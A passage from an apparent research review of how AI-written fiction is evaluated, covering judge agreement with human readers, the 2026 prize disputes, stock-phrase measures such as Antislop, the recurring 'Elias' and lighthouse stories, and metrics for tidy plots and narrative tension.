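Chakrabarty's group later had experts edit AI drafts and used the edits, along with other expert labels, to build tests of writing quality. Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on five test sets that the group released. The model predicts Reddit votes correctly 78 per cent of the time, but it did no better than guessing on three of the five sets, and its best result was 67 per cent. The texts differ as well as the readers, since the group's sets mostly contain edited AI drafts and LitBench contains whole stories by people. Even so, a model that predicts Reddit votes well can still fail to predict expert judgments.

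### How good is the human standard?

Popularity is an imperfect measure of quality. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of feedback on Reddit, treats a post's score as a sign of community approval, not a guarantee of quality. Fein and colleagues concede that jokes, posting time and an author's reputation can attract votes.

Readers' shared preferences are also hard to put into words, which is a problem for any rubric. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts. For fiction, these included Reddit votes, book deals and magazine editors' picks. The team trained one model on the texts and another only on scores from programs and the best rubrics they could find. In mathematics, coding, law and journalism, the scores accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference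 that the model trained on the texts could predict. In creative writing, humour and peer review, they accounted for 61 to 85 per cent. Across all the fields, community votes were the hardest preferences to capture with scores. The difficulty of putting preferences into words may be why the reward models in LitBench, which learned from examples, beat every judge that worked from written instructions.

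Another weakness of quick votes is that they favour confident prose and polished formatting, according to Surge, which says people often vote after a few seconds on LMArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Surge has seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there, an error a casual voter can easily miss. Surge is criticising a competing method, but the point is plausible for long stories, whose faults may only appear several pages in.

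Readers who take more time don't always agree either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI stories. Both stories in a pair were written from the same prompt, one by a "reasoning" model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one by a model without this training. Two readers chosen at random agreed on the better story only 53.8 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. An earlier study using the same criteria reached about 0.72, but its stories differed far more in quality.

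The students were probably not choosing at random. Individual readers had recurring priorities, and the share of pairs in which they preferred the reasoning model ranged from 37 to 80 per cent. *The Reader is the Metric* also attributes conflicting verdicts on AI fiction to readers' differing priorities. It fits a separate model to each reader's preferences and then groups readers into profiles, because one average would hide these differences. Readers agree more when the gaps in quality are large. Fein and colleagues cite work from 1982 in which experts largely agreed on how to rank prose and poetry. But top models now write at a similar level, so readers often disagree on the comparisons that decide a leaderboard.

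### The prize disputes of 2026

In 2026 several literary prizes went to stories that many readers suspected an AI had written. The best-known case was the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press (2026), a team of readers and then five judges narrowed 7,806 entries to five regional winners. One was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. After the magazine *Granta* published it in May, the writer Nabeel Qureshi said its sentence patterns showed that ChatGPT had written it. Pangram's AI detector classified the whole text as AI-generated. Pangram (2026), which sells the detector, also flagged two more of that year's regional winners and one from 2025.

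Nazir denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation decided against using detectors and interviewed the winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June, its director-general announced that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* announced that it would stop publishing the winners (The Indian Express, 2026, *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove' wins Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

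A similar dispute followed in October over "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, which had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers interviewed the author and the judges and had an investigator analyse the metadata of the drafts. They found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award on the prize's *Press* page on 11 November. But The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter whose writer trusts Pangram's detector, reports that the publisher Éditions du Boréal dropped a debut novelist whose book had won a prize, after an investigation found traces of AI in the metadata of some documents.

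The detector and the official reviews contradict each other about the Commonwealth and Caine winners, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. The disputes are still evidence about expert taste, whoever wrote the stories. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* quotes the Caribbean judge, Sharma Taylor, who admired Nazir's "precise yet richly evocative" language. Other readers mocked lines such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". A columnist in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'* called the story a failure and asked whether a human had judged it. Taylor praised the kind of dense imagery that Surge's writers marked down, so an LLM judge that rewards ornate prose agrees with some professionals and disagrees with others.

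Prize judges may also lack the experience with AI writing that made other readers suspicious. Qureshi said that anyone who had used GPT-4o for five minutes would know the voice. A judge who seldom reads AI fiction may not recognize its stock phrases.

### What 73 per cent agreement means

If readers often disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them, so 100 per cent is the wrong target. Suppose that for every pair a share *p* of readers prefers the more popular story. Two readers chosen at random then agree with probability

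*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The best possible judge would always pick the more popular story, and it would match a random reader with probability *p*. Solving for *p* gives the ceiling:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2

For the seven students, *a* was 0.538, so *p* is about 0.64. Even a perfect judge could match an individual student on only about 64 per cent of those pairs, and on fewer if the students were more divided on some pairs than on others. By the same formula, if readers agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time, a perfect judge would score 73 per cent.

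LitBench has a higher ceiling because it compares the judge with vote totals, in which many individual quirks cancel out. The exact ceiling is unknown, but trained reward models reach 78 per cent, so it is at least that high. Claude, at 73 per cent, could therefore improve, though some of the improvement may require learning Reddit's particular tastes, which a judge of literary quality doesn't need.

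For a leaderboard, the kind of errors a judge makes matters as much as the number. Suppose readers prefer model A's stories to model B's 60 per cent of the time, and a judge agrees with readers on 73 per cent of pairs and errs at random on the rest. The judge will then pick A in about 55 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27). A's lead shrinks, but with enough stories A still ranks above B.

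The study of the seven students also used a panel of LLM judges, chosen because its scores had matched human ratings fairly well on older stories. The panel preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students did so in 55 per cent of their votes. On the 20 pairs that set DeepSeek-R1 against the older DeepSeek-V3, the students slightly preferred V3, but the panel chose R1 19 times. The panel also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, with a correlation of −0.70 between score and sentence length. If it was rewarding short sentences, that bias would not average out over a larger sample, which would only make the panel's preference look more certain.

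## How is stock phrasing measured, and where do the phrases come from?

A program can measure stock phrasing without anyone judging the story. It counts how often a model uses a word or phrase and compares that with how often people use it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, define the over-representation ratio of a pattern *p* as its frequency in model text divided by its frequency in human text:

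*ρ*(*p*) = *f*_LLM(*p*) / *f*_human(*p*)

In the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, for example, "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The ratio is about 900.

The team, which includes EQ-Bench's creator, Samuel Paech, had each model write 2,000 pieces from prompts posted on Reddit. These are some of the highest ratios for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google:

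| Word or three-word phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The program drops very common words before it counts phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" includes "her heart hammered against her ribs".

### How the ratio depends on the human corpus

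A ratio of 85,513 is possible only because people hardly ever use the name Elara. When the human frequency is that small, the choice of human corpus can change the result enormously. Dividing Hamilton and Mimno's rates for AI stories by the rates they give for three human corpora shows the effect:

| Human corpus | Ratio for "Elias" | Ratio for "Elara" |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 900 | None (human rate rounds to zero) |
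| Stories from r/WritingPrompts | 1,900 | 37,000 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's web data | 600 | 1,000 |

The Reddit corpus has six uses of "Elara" in about 184 million words, so twelve more would cut the ratio to a third. The web data may also include some AI writing, which would raise its rate for "Elara" and lower the ratio.

Paech and colleagues compare phrase frequencies with those in Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg, but they compare single-word frequencies with wordfreq, a library of word frequencies in general text. "Stammered" is more common in novels than in news reports, so part of its ratio probably reflects the difference between fiction and other writing.

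A high ratio also doesn't mean that readers see the phrase often. Some models use the construction "It's not X, it's Y" at 6.3 times the human rate, which is far below the figures for Gemma. But people already use this construction fairly often, so the increase is easy to notice.

### Which phrases models share

To compare models, Paech and colleagues listed each model's most over-represented patterns: 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases. A pattern had to occur in answers to at least three prompts, which excluded words repeated in only one long story, such as the hero's name. They then grouped models whose lists ranked the same patterns similarly. Models from the same family ended up close together, and the lists differed noticeably between families.

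Across 67 models, "flickered" is on 98.5 per cent of the word lists, and "voice barely whisper" is on 68.7 per cent of the lists of three-word phrases. A few entries probably reflect the prompts. "Containment" and "addendum", which are on about three-quarters of the lists, sound like words from an official report that some prompts asked for.

The resemblance within model families suggests that each developer's data or methods affect the phrasing. The words that nearly all models share could come from anything the developers have in common, including web text, examples written by the same older assistants, and safety training. The lists alone can't separate these causes.

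### Removing the phrases

It is hard to ban a phrase because many tokens are only fragments of words. If a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks other words that start with it. The Antislop sampler therefore waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then backtracks to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

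*p*_new = *p*_old × 10^(−10*s*)

The strength *s* runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban). Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, *s* is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. At some point the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next-best word, "mural", 0.0005. The sampler reduces 0.99 to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", so a min_p setting of 0.1 rules it out and the model writes "tapestry". A moderate ban therefore removes a listed word only where the model has a good alternative.

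Going back so often is slow. With lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns, the sampler reduced writing speed by 69 to 96 per cent. The team therefore also developed a way to train the phrases out of the model, called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each training example is a text that breaks off just before a banned phrase, such as "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected next token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Let *y* be the score that the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. For each chosen token *c* and the rejected token *r*, the basic loss is

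*L* = log(1 + e^(*m* − (*y_c* − *y_r*)))

The loss falls as the alternative pulls ahead, and training stops pushing once its lead reaches the margin *m*. Additional penalties keep the scores of all other tokens near their original values. Ordinary DPO lacks these limits, and Paech and colleagues trained Gemma with it on the same material for comparison:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
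|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The sampler removed every banned pattern, and its output scored slightly above the original for quality. FTPO worked less well on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66 per cent of the patterns.

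GPT-5 gave the quality marks based on six criteria: spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. The marks are good evidence that FTPO didn't damage the prose, but much weaker evidence that readers would enjoy the stories more.

The results also suggest that a model can be safe without using stock phrases, since the training targeted particular words and was unrelated to what the model refuses. However, Paech and colleagues did not test refusals afterwards, and the phrases could still have come from safety training even if they are easy to remove.

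New favourites can also replace the old ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. With *N* characters, of whom *cᵢ* have name *i*, this is

*SR* = Σ *cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

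The average was 7.3 per cent. Telling each model not to use its 20 most common names cut it to about 1.6 per cent, but most of the remaining repetition came from new names, such as "Hemlock", which Gemma began to use often. In English stories, the share of characters with names found in official records of real first names fell from 52 to 20 per cent. A Gemma model trained with FTPO also avoided its banned names but used others more often. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference.

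In a much more effective method, the model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and a program picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This alone removed 89 per cent of the repetition. Adding a record of names already used, and rejecting the frequent ones, brought the average down to 0.4 per cent. The tuned models could therefore still produce many names, though they seldom did so unprompted. Better names did not make the plots more varied, though. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues stopped supplying a set of pictures for each story to include, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called.

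### What experts mean by "slop"

Counting phrases captures only part of what people dislike. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop. The list of seven faults they built from the answers has no separate category for overused vocabulary. It covers low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

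Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text was slop, and marked the passages with faults. Three editors did most of the annotation. They often marked the same passages, with 64 to 80 per cent of one editor's overlapping with another's, depending on the pair. But they barely agreed on which texts were slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. These scores are low partly because the editors called few texts slop, but a measure that corrects for that still reached only 0.21.

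Irrelevance was the strongest predictor of the overall label, followed by low density and tone. The ratio in *Antislop* can't detect irrelevance, so a news article could repeat its opening paragraph three times in different words and get a perfect score. In fiction, a gripping story could also score worse because it contains a stock phrase such as "a hammering heart". Shaib and colleagues did not study fiction, and some of their categories, such as factual errors, would have to be redefined for it.

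Language models could not replace the editors. Given the same guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled between 3 and 8 per cent of the texts as slop, while people labelled about 35 per cent. The models' agreement with people was close to chance. This is another reason for caution about GPT-5's quality marks, since a model that seldom recognises slop in news may also miss it in stories.

### Do raters reward the words?

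Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show whether a word became common during post-training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 51.4 times. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the original abstracts.

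The tuned Llama had gone through instruction tuning, safety training and preference training, so Juzek and Ward couldn't tell from the comparison which was responsible. They therefore tested whether raters like such words. They made 30 pairs of similar abstracts, one with many of the words and one with few, and recruited participants mainly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants preferred the version with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 choices.

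This is a small preference, but training on many comparisons could magnify it. It has no obvious connection with safety, since both abstracts in each pair were harmless. However, when the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time. Scientific abstracts are also very different from fiction, where raters may like different words.

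*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument to the "not X but Y" construction, and suggests that web advertising copy is one source and RLHF is probably the decisive one. The paper supports the RLHF explanation mostly by analogy, reasoning that if preference training can spread single words, it could also spread a sentence pattern.

### The lighthouse study

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the words directly in the training data. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model answered each of five plain requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times.

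Another model extracted the first names, settings and professions from the 20,000 stories. A statistical test for sharp drops in frequency then identified a core of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor; and the setting lighthouse. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

The 88 per cent also includes stories about, for example, a baker, so IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) is wrong to report that they were all about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The most common names also differed by model. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, while Claude used it only nine times. GPT-5.4 Mini used "Mara" most often, and Olmo used "Elara". All four often wrote about lighthouses, especially Claude, which called 56 per cent of its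 stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

People use these words far less often. In 272,600 stories of about the same average length from r/WritingPrompts, at most 1.4 per cent contain any of the 11, a figure that assumes no story contains more than one. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Reddit's prompts supply a subject and the models had to invent one. But the difference is too large to be explained by people's own fondness for writing about lighthouses.

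The web text used to train Olmo's base model doesn't explain it either. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find the fiction in that text, and "Elara" appeared in this fiction 1.2 times per million words, compared with 1,221 in the AI stories. The words were more common in the 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data. "Elias" appeared there 52.7 times per million words, about 20 times its rate in novels but far below the 2,428 in the models' stories. Only 3,053 of the post-training stories, just under 4 per cent, contained a core word.

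The share rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(These counts add up to 3,010, slightly less than the total that the study gives elsewhere.)

The table doesn't establish that the later stages taught Olmo to write about lighthouses. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. If Elias is equally common in the rejected ones, DPO would do little to make the model use the name more often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it isn't trained to copy the stories in the data. SFT does train the model to copy, and it has the most core stories, although its share is the lowest.

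The words are also much more common in some data sets than in others. Multiplying each share by the number of stories gives a rough count:

| Data set | Material | Stories | Share with a core word | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real users' requests to a chatbot | 59,276 | 2.6% | 1,540 |
| Labelled only "DPO" | Mixed preference data | 4,990 | 8.1% | 400 |
| IF_multi_constraints | Requests with several precise constraints | 1,650 | 20.4% | 340 |
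| persona-precise-if | Requests with precise constraints | 3,988 | 6.9% | 280 |
| UltraFeedback | General requests | 341 | 13.8% | 50 |
| WildGuardMix | Safety | 101 | 22.8% | 23 |

WildChat's low share may reflect what its users wanted. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and a request for a story about a known character gives a model little reason to invent one named Elias.

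Elias may still have come from WildChat. IBM reports that WildChat has 166 conversations featuring Elias, and that he spread further when developers built newer data sets from the output of models trained on it. Hamilton compared this spread to that of a virus. Any route from WildChat to Olmo 3 Think would have to be indirect, because Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers to the WildChat prompts. Olmo could have picked up Elias from R1's writing habits, but nobody has traced each step.

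### Does the lighthouse come from safety training?

Hamilton and Mimno noticed that many of the post-training stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters, while Olmo typically avoids adult content in its own. They speculate that alignment teaches models to prefer the "safest" stories they have seen, but leave the question to future research. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, also hedged, writing that guardrails "might be related". Other press coverage was less careful. IBM stated as fact that steering models away from adult or copyrighted material had pushed them towards Elias, and VICE's *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* presented safety and alignment training as the likely explanation.

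Safety training does not seem to supply many of the lighthouse stories directly. The safety data set WildGuardMix contributes 38,315 prompts to SFT but has only 101 stories, so it supplies about 23 of the 3,053 core stories, or less than 1 per cent. Lighthouse stories make up a higher share of its stories than in any other listed data set, but IF_multi_constraints, which teaches models to follow instructions, has almost as high a share and supplies about 15 times as many.

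Even those 23 stories may not teach safety. *WildGuard* (2024), which describes the data set, lists among its sources 6,000 harmless prompts from a collection about helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the answers to Olmo's safety prompts, so the lighthouses in those answers may simply come from R1.

The study doesn't list Olmo's other safety sets, including WildJailbreak, separately, and their stories may be in the mixed categories. If every core story in those categories came from safety data, safety data would account for about 690 core stories, still less than a quarter. However, Hamilton and Mimno mainly conclude that a few examples can have a very large effect, which could also be true of safety examples.

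Their own conjecture is that training makes the model avoid riskier stories, leaving the lighthouse among the safe ones, so the safety data needn't mention Elias. Avoidance could contribute to the result but can't produce it alone. If the model dropped every unsafe story and imitated the rest in proportion, it would have to drop about 75,500 of the 78,958 stories, or 96 per cent, and keep all 3,053 with a core word for 88.3 per cent of the remainder to contain one. It is hard to believe that so many stories are unsafe. Something must also make the model favour lighthouses over other harmless subjects.

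The prompt's lack of detail may be part of the explanation. Most training stories answer a more specific prompt than "Write a story", and core words could be much more common in answers to such bare prompts. Hamilton and Mimno did not report the share of those answers that contain core words. They also did not retrain Olmo without the lighthouse stories or without the safety data to see whether Elias disappeared.

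## Do models resolve their stories too early and too neatly?

Some studies of AI stories record whether the ending is happy, others measure how neatly the plot and its meaning fit together, and one measures how early a reader could have guessed the outcome. A story can do badly on one of these measures and well on the others.

### Happy endings

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives early figures on happy endings. The researchers took 819 plot summaries of recent, fairly obscure films from Wikipedia. For each film, they gave GPT-4 the genre, a reworded title and the opening situation, and had it write its own version. Annotators who had studied English or analysed stories before then labelled 440 of the summaries, with three people reading each one.

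The annotators assigned every summary to one of seven story arcs, which trace the main character's fortunes. The scheme extends one by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. In a separate test, the team asked GPT-4 for each arc by name and checked how often it delivered:

| Arc | The character's fortunes | GPT-4 wrote it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | Rise | 57% |
| Riches to rags | Fall | 33% |
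| Man in a hole | Fall, then rise | 71% |
| Double man in a hole | Fall, rise, fall, rise | 54% |
| Icarus | Rise, then fall | 67% |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | 33% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 64% |

When it wasn't assigned an arc, GPT-4 wrote "man in a hole" more than half the time. This was also the most common arc in the human summaries, but two of the sad arcs were nearly absent from GPT-4's. "Riches to rags" made up 14.6 per cent of the human summaries and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's, while "Oedipus" made up 9.3 per cent of the human summaries and 1.7 per cent of GPT-4's. The cheerful "rags to riches" was more common in GPT-4's summaries, at 13.0 per cent compared with 4.4 per cent of the human ones.

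GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human summaries did, but it placed the early turning points, such as the moment when the character commits to a goal, about where people did. One annotator complained that the characters never faced real risk and that conflicts ended through "talking it out" or some "community effort".

Tian and colleagues suggest RLHF as "one possible explanation", since it may push a model towards a positive, helpful stance. They didn't test this or compare GPT-4 with an untuned version. The table also isn't evidence of a general block on unhappy endings. GPT-4 often failed to write "riches to rags" on request, but it failed just as often with "Cinderella", which ends well. It managed "Icarus" and "Oedipus", which end badly, about two times in three.

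A larger collection from a later model shows the same tendency towards reconciliation. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most share a plot in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that its people have lost touch with their traditions and organises a community event to revive those traditions. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches the dances. The stories contain almost no romance, and real conflicts appear only in softened form.

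Rettberg and Wigers attribute the sameness mainly to language models reproducing the most common patterns in their training text and dropping the unusual ones. They point out that Hallmark films had a uniform small-town plot long before AI. Their study also had no untuned model for comparison, so it could not test this explanation.

Relationships between characters also tend to be more positive in AI stories. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, turned science-fiction stories into networks in which each link between two characters has a positive or negative weight. The average weight was significantly higher in the AI stories. Characters who got on well also formed dense groups, and hostile relationships were sparse.

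### Tidy plots

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and examines construction more than mood. The study took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books. A language model derived a writing prompt from each story, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote their own stories from these prompts. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

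The team needed questions that could reveal differences between the authors. GPT-5.1 reduced 600 of the stories to structured outlines of their characters, events, timelines and other elements, compared outlines that came from the same prompt, and used the comparisons to generate questions with fixed answers. The team merged near-duplicates until 304 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story.

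A classifier learned to tell human from AI stories using only these answers. Without the 47 questions that concern style, it reached a macro-F1 score of 93.2 per cent. The F1 score for a group combines precision *P*, the share of stories given that label that really belong to the group, with recall *R*, the share of the group that the classifier finds:

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for human and AI stories. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a program that labelled every story AI-written would be right five times out of six. Including the style questions raised the score to 96.0 per cent.

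Russell and colleagues describe AI stories as more "thematically explicit" and "causally tidy". These phrases summarise answers such as the following:

| Question or answer | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| How explicitly does the story state its themes or morals? (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| The narrator comments on the themes | 52% | 77% |
| How continuous is the chain of causes from the first incident to the ending? (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
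| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices decide the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| The conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The story treats the main character's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

The writers who worked with GPT-3.5 had complained of thematic explicitness, in the form of stories that closed with a lesson. Causal tidiness means one event leads to the next along a single line, with few side plots or loose ends. Each difference between the human and AI stories is moderate. More than half of the narrators in the human stories also comment on their themes, and the human average for causal continuity is close to 4 out of 5. The classifier does well because it combines many such differences.

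The team's prompts may have enlarged some of these differences. Each prompt was supposed to preserve the original story's thematic direction, so the models began with a statement of the theme, which may have made them more likely to spell it out. Length could also have affected the comparison of subplots, because the human stories averaged 6,400 words and those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000. The classifier scored the same 93.2 per cent on a sample matched for length, so length doesn't explain its success, but the team didn't repeat the subplot comparison on that sample.

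Changing the wording of a story hardly affects these measures. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, overwritten passages and needless explanation in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell from 95.5 to 93.9 per cent.

### An audit of the StoryScope measurements

*StoryScope* also reports that the five models' stories cluster together, apart from the human ones. Some of that resemblance could come from the prompts, since two writers with the same characters and premise will naturally make some of the same choices. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tested this on 51,240 of the AI stories. The test compares *D*_same, the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, with *D*_matched, the distance when the prompts differ but have similar content:

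*RCI* = (*D*_matched − *D*_same)/*D*_matched

The index came to 0.409, so stories from the same prompt were about 41 per cent closer together. This estimate changes considerably with the choice of comparison. When Payam used only the nearest other prompt and required it to be very similar, the index fell to 0.250, though this left only 690 prompts.

The audit also raises doubts about the answers themselves. Payam reread 400 of the stories and recoded 14 of the features, starting from labels that an AI had suggested. The index on this sample was 0.380 with the original answers and 0.187 with the new ones. Payam and Gemini agreed fairly often on the overall shape of the plot (77 per cent of stories) and on whether it had a single climax (79.5 per cent). They agreed in only 29 per cent of stories on how explicit the causal links were, and in 34.5 per cent on how fully the ending closed the story.

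Those last two features are close to what people mean by a tidy resolution. Russell and colleagues had found much better agreement between Gemini and two human annotators, with an average kappa of 0.84, but they checked only 12 stories. Payam's labels could also be wrong. If Gemini overestimates closure equally in all stories, the gap between human and AI fiction would remain. The gap would be less certain if Gemini's error differs between the two, which Payam couldn't check because the audit included no human-written stories.

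### The 100-Endings measure

A tidy plot may still keep its readers in suspense. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, try to measure suspense, or what they call narrative tension, by asking how hard it is to predict the ending from each point in the story. Their 100-Endings method works as follows:

1. A program divides the story into sentences and selects points between 10 and 99 per cent of the way through.
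2. At each point, the open model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, at a high temperature so that the guesses vary.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and decides whether they match.
4. The share of guesses that fail to match is the "no-rate" at that point.

If *mᵢⱼ* is 1 when guess *j* at point *i* fails and 0 when it matches, then

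*NR*(*i*) = (1/100) Σ *mᵢⱼ*, summed over the 100 guesses

A story's mean no-rate is the average over all its points. Its late no-rate uses only the points at which the reader has seen at least 80 per cent of the text.

Suppose the program tested the story of Elias and Mara at just five points, along with a version in which Mara keeps her reasons for coming home to herself. The results might look like this:

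| Share of the story read | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Mean | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara forgives Elias over supper | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.075 |
| Mara hides her reasons | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Both stories are hard to predict at first. After the reconciliation, nearly every guess about the first one is right.

Sui and colleagues applied the method to 261 stories from *The New Yorker*, two sets of 100 amateur stories, and 320 stories by the ten models then at the top of EQ-Bench. They also had EQ-Bench's judge mark stories from each group with the benchmark's rubric:

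| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Rubric score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur, not curated) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models' stories were the most predictable, particularly near the end, and they also lost tension faster. Over the ten points after a peak in the no-rate, the magazine's stories kept 52 per cent of that peak and the models' stories kept 23 per cent.

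On the rubric, individual leading models scored about 82 to 84, above the magazine's 78.6, though the magazine scored well above both amateur sets. None of the rubric's criteria measures tension directly. Eight cover related qualities, including reader engagement and an unsurprising plot, but GPT-5.2 beat the magazine on those as well, by 83.9 to 78.4.

The magazine's deficit against the ten models together could be chance, because its average comes from 53 stories and has a margin of error of about four points. GPT-5.2's lead on stories of similar length is less likely to be chance. The rubric more reliably shows a huge gap between professionals and amateurs but no professional advantage over the models.

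Much of the overall gap in predictability comes from comparing long stories with short ones, though the models remain more predictable at similar lengths. The magazine's stories averaged 3,365 words and the models' 1,367, and longer stories tended to have higher late no-rates. The gap in late no-rate between the magazine and the models is 0.39 across all lengths, 0.26 among stories of 1,800 to 3,100 words, and only 0.10 among stories of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words (0.325 for the magazine and 0.222 for the models).

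Genre explains less. The magazine's love stories had a mean no-rate of 0.746, compared with 0.564 for stories that models wrote from romance prompts.

### Do readers feel the same tension?

Five humanities scholars rated the tension in six AI stories from 1 to 5 without knowing the stories' no-rates. Stories with higher no-rates tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.657), but with only six stories, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 16 per cent of the time. One story with a no-rate of 0.865 got an average rating of 2.6, barely above the 2.4 for a story with a no-rate of 0.449.

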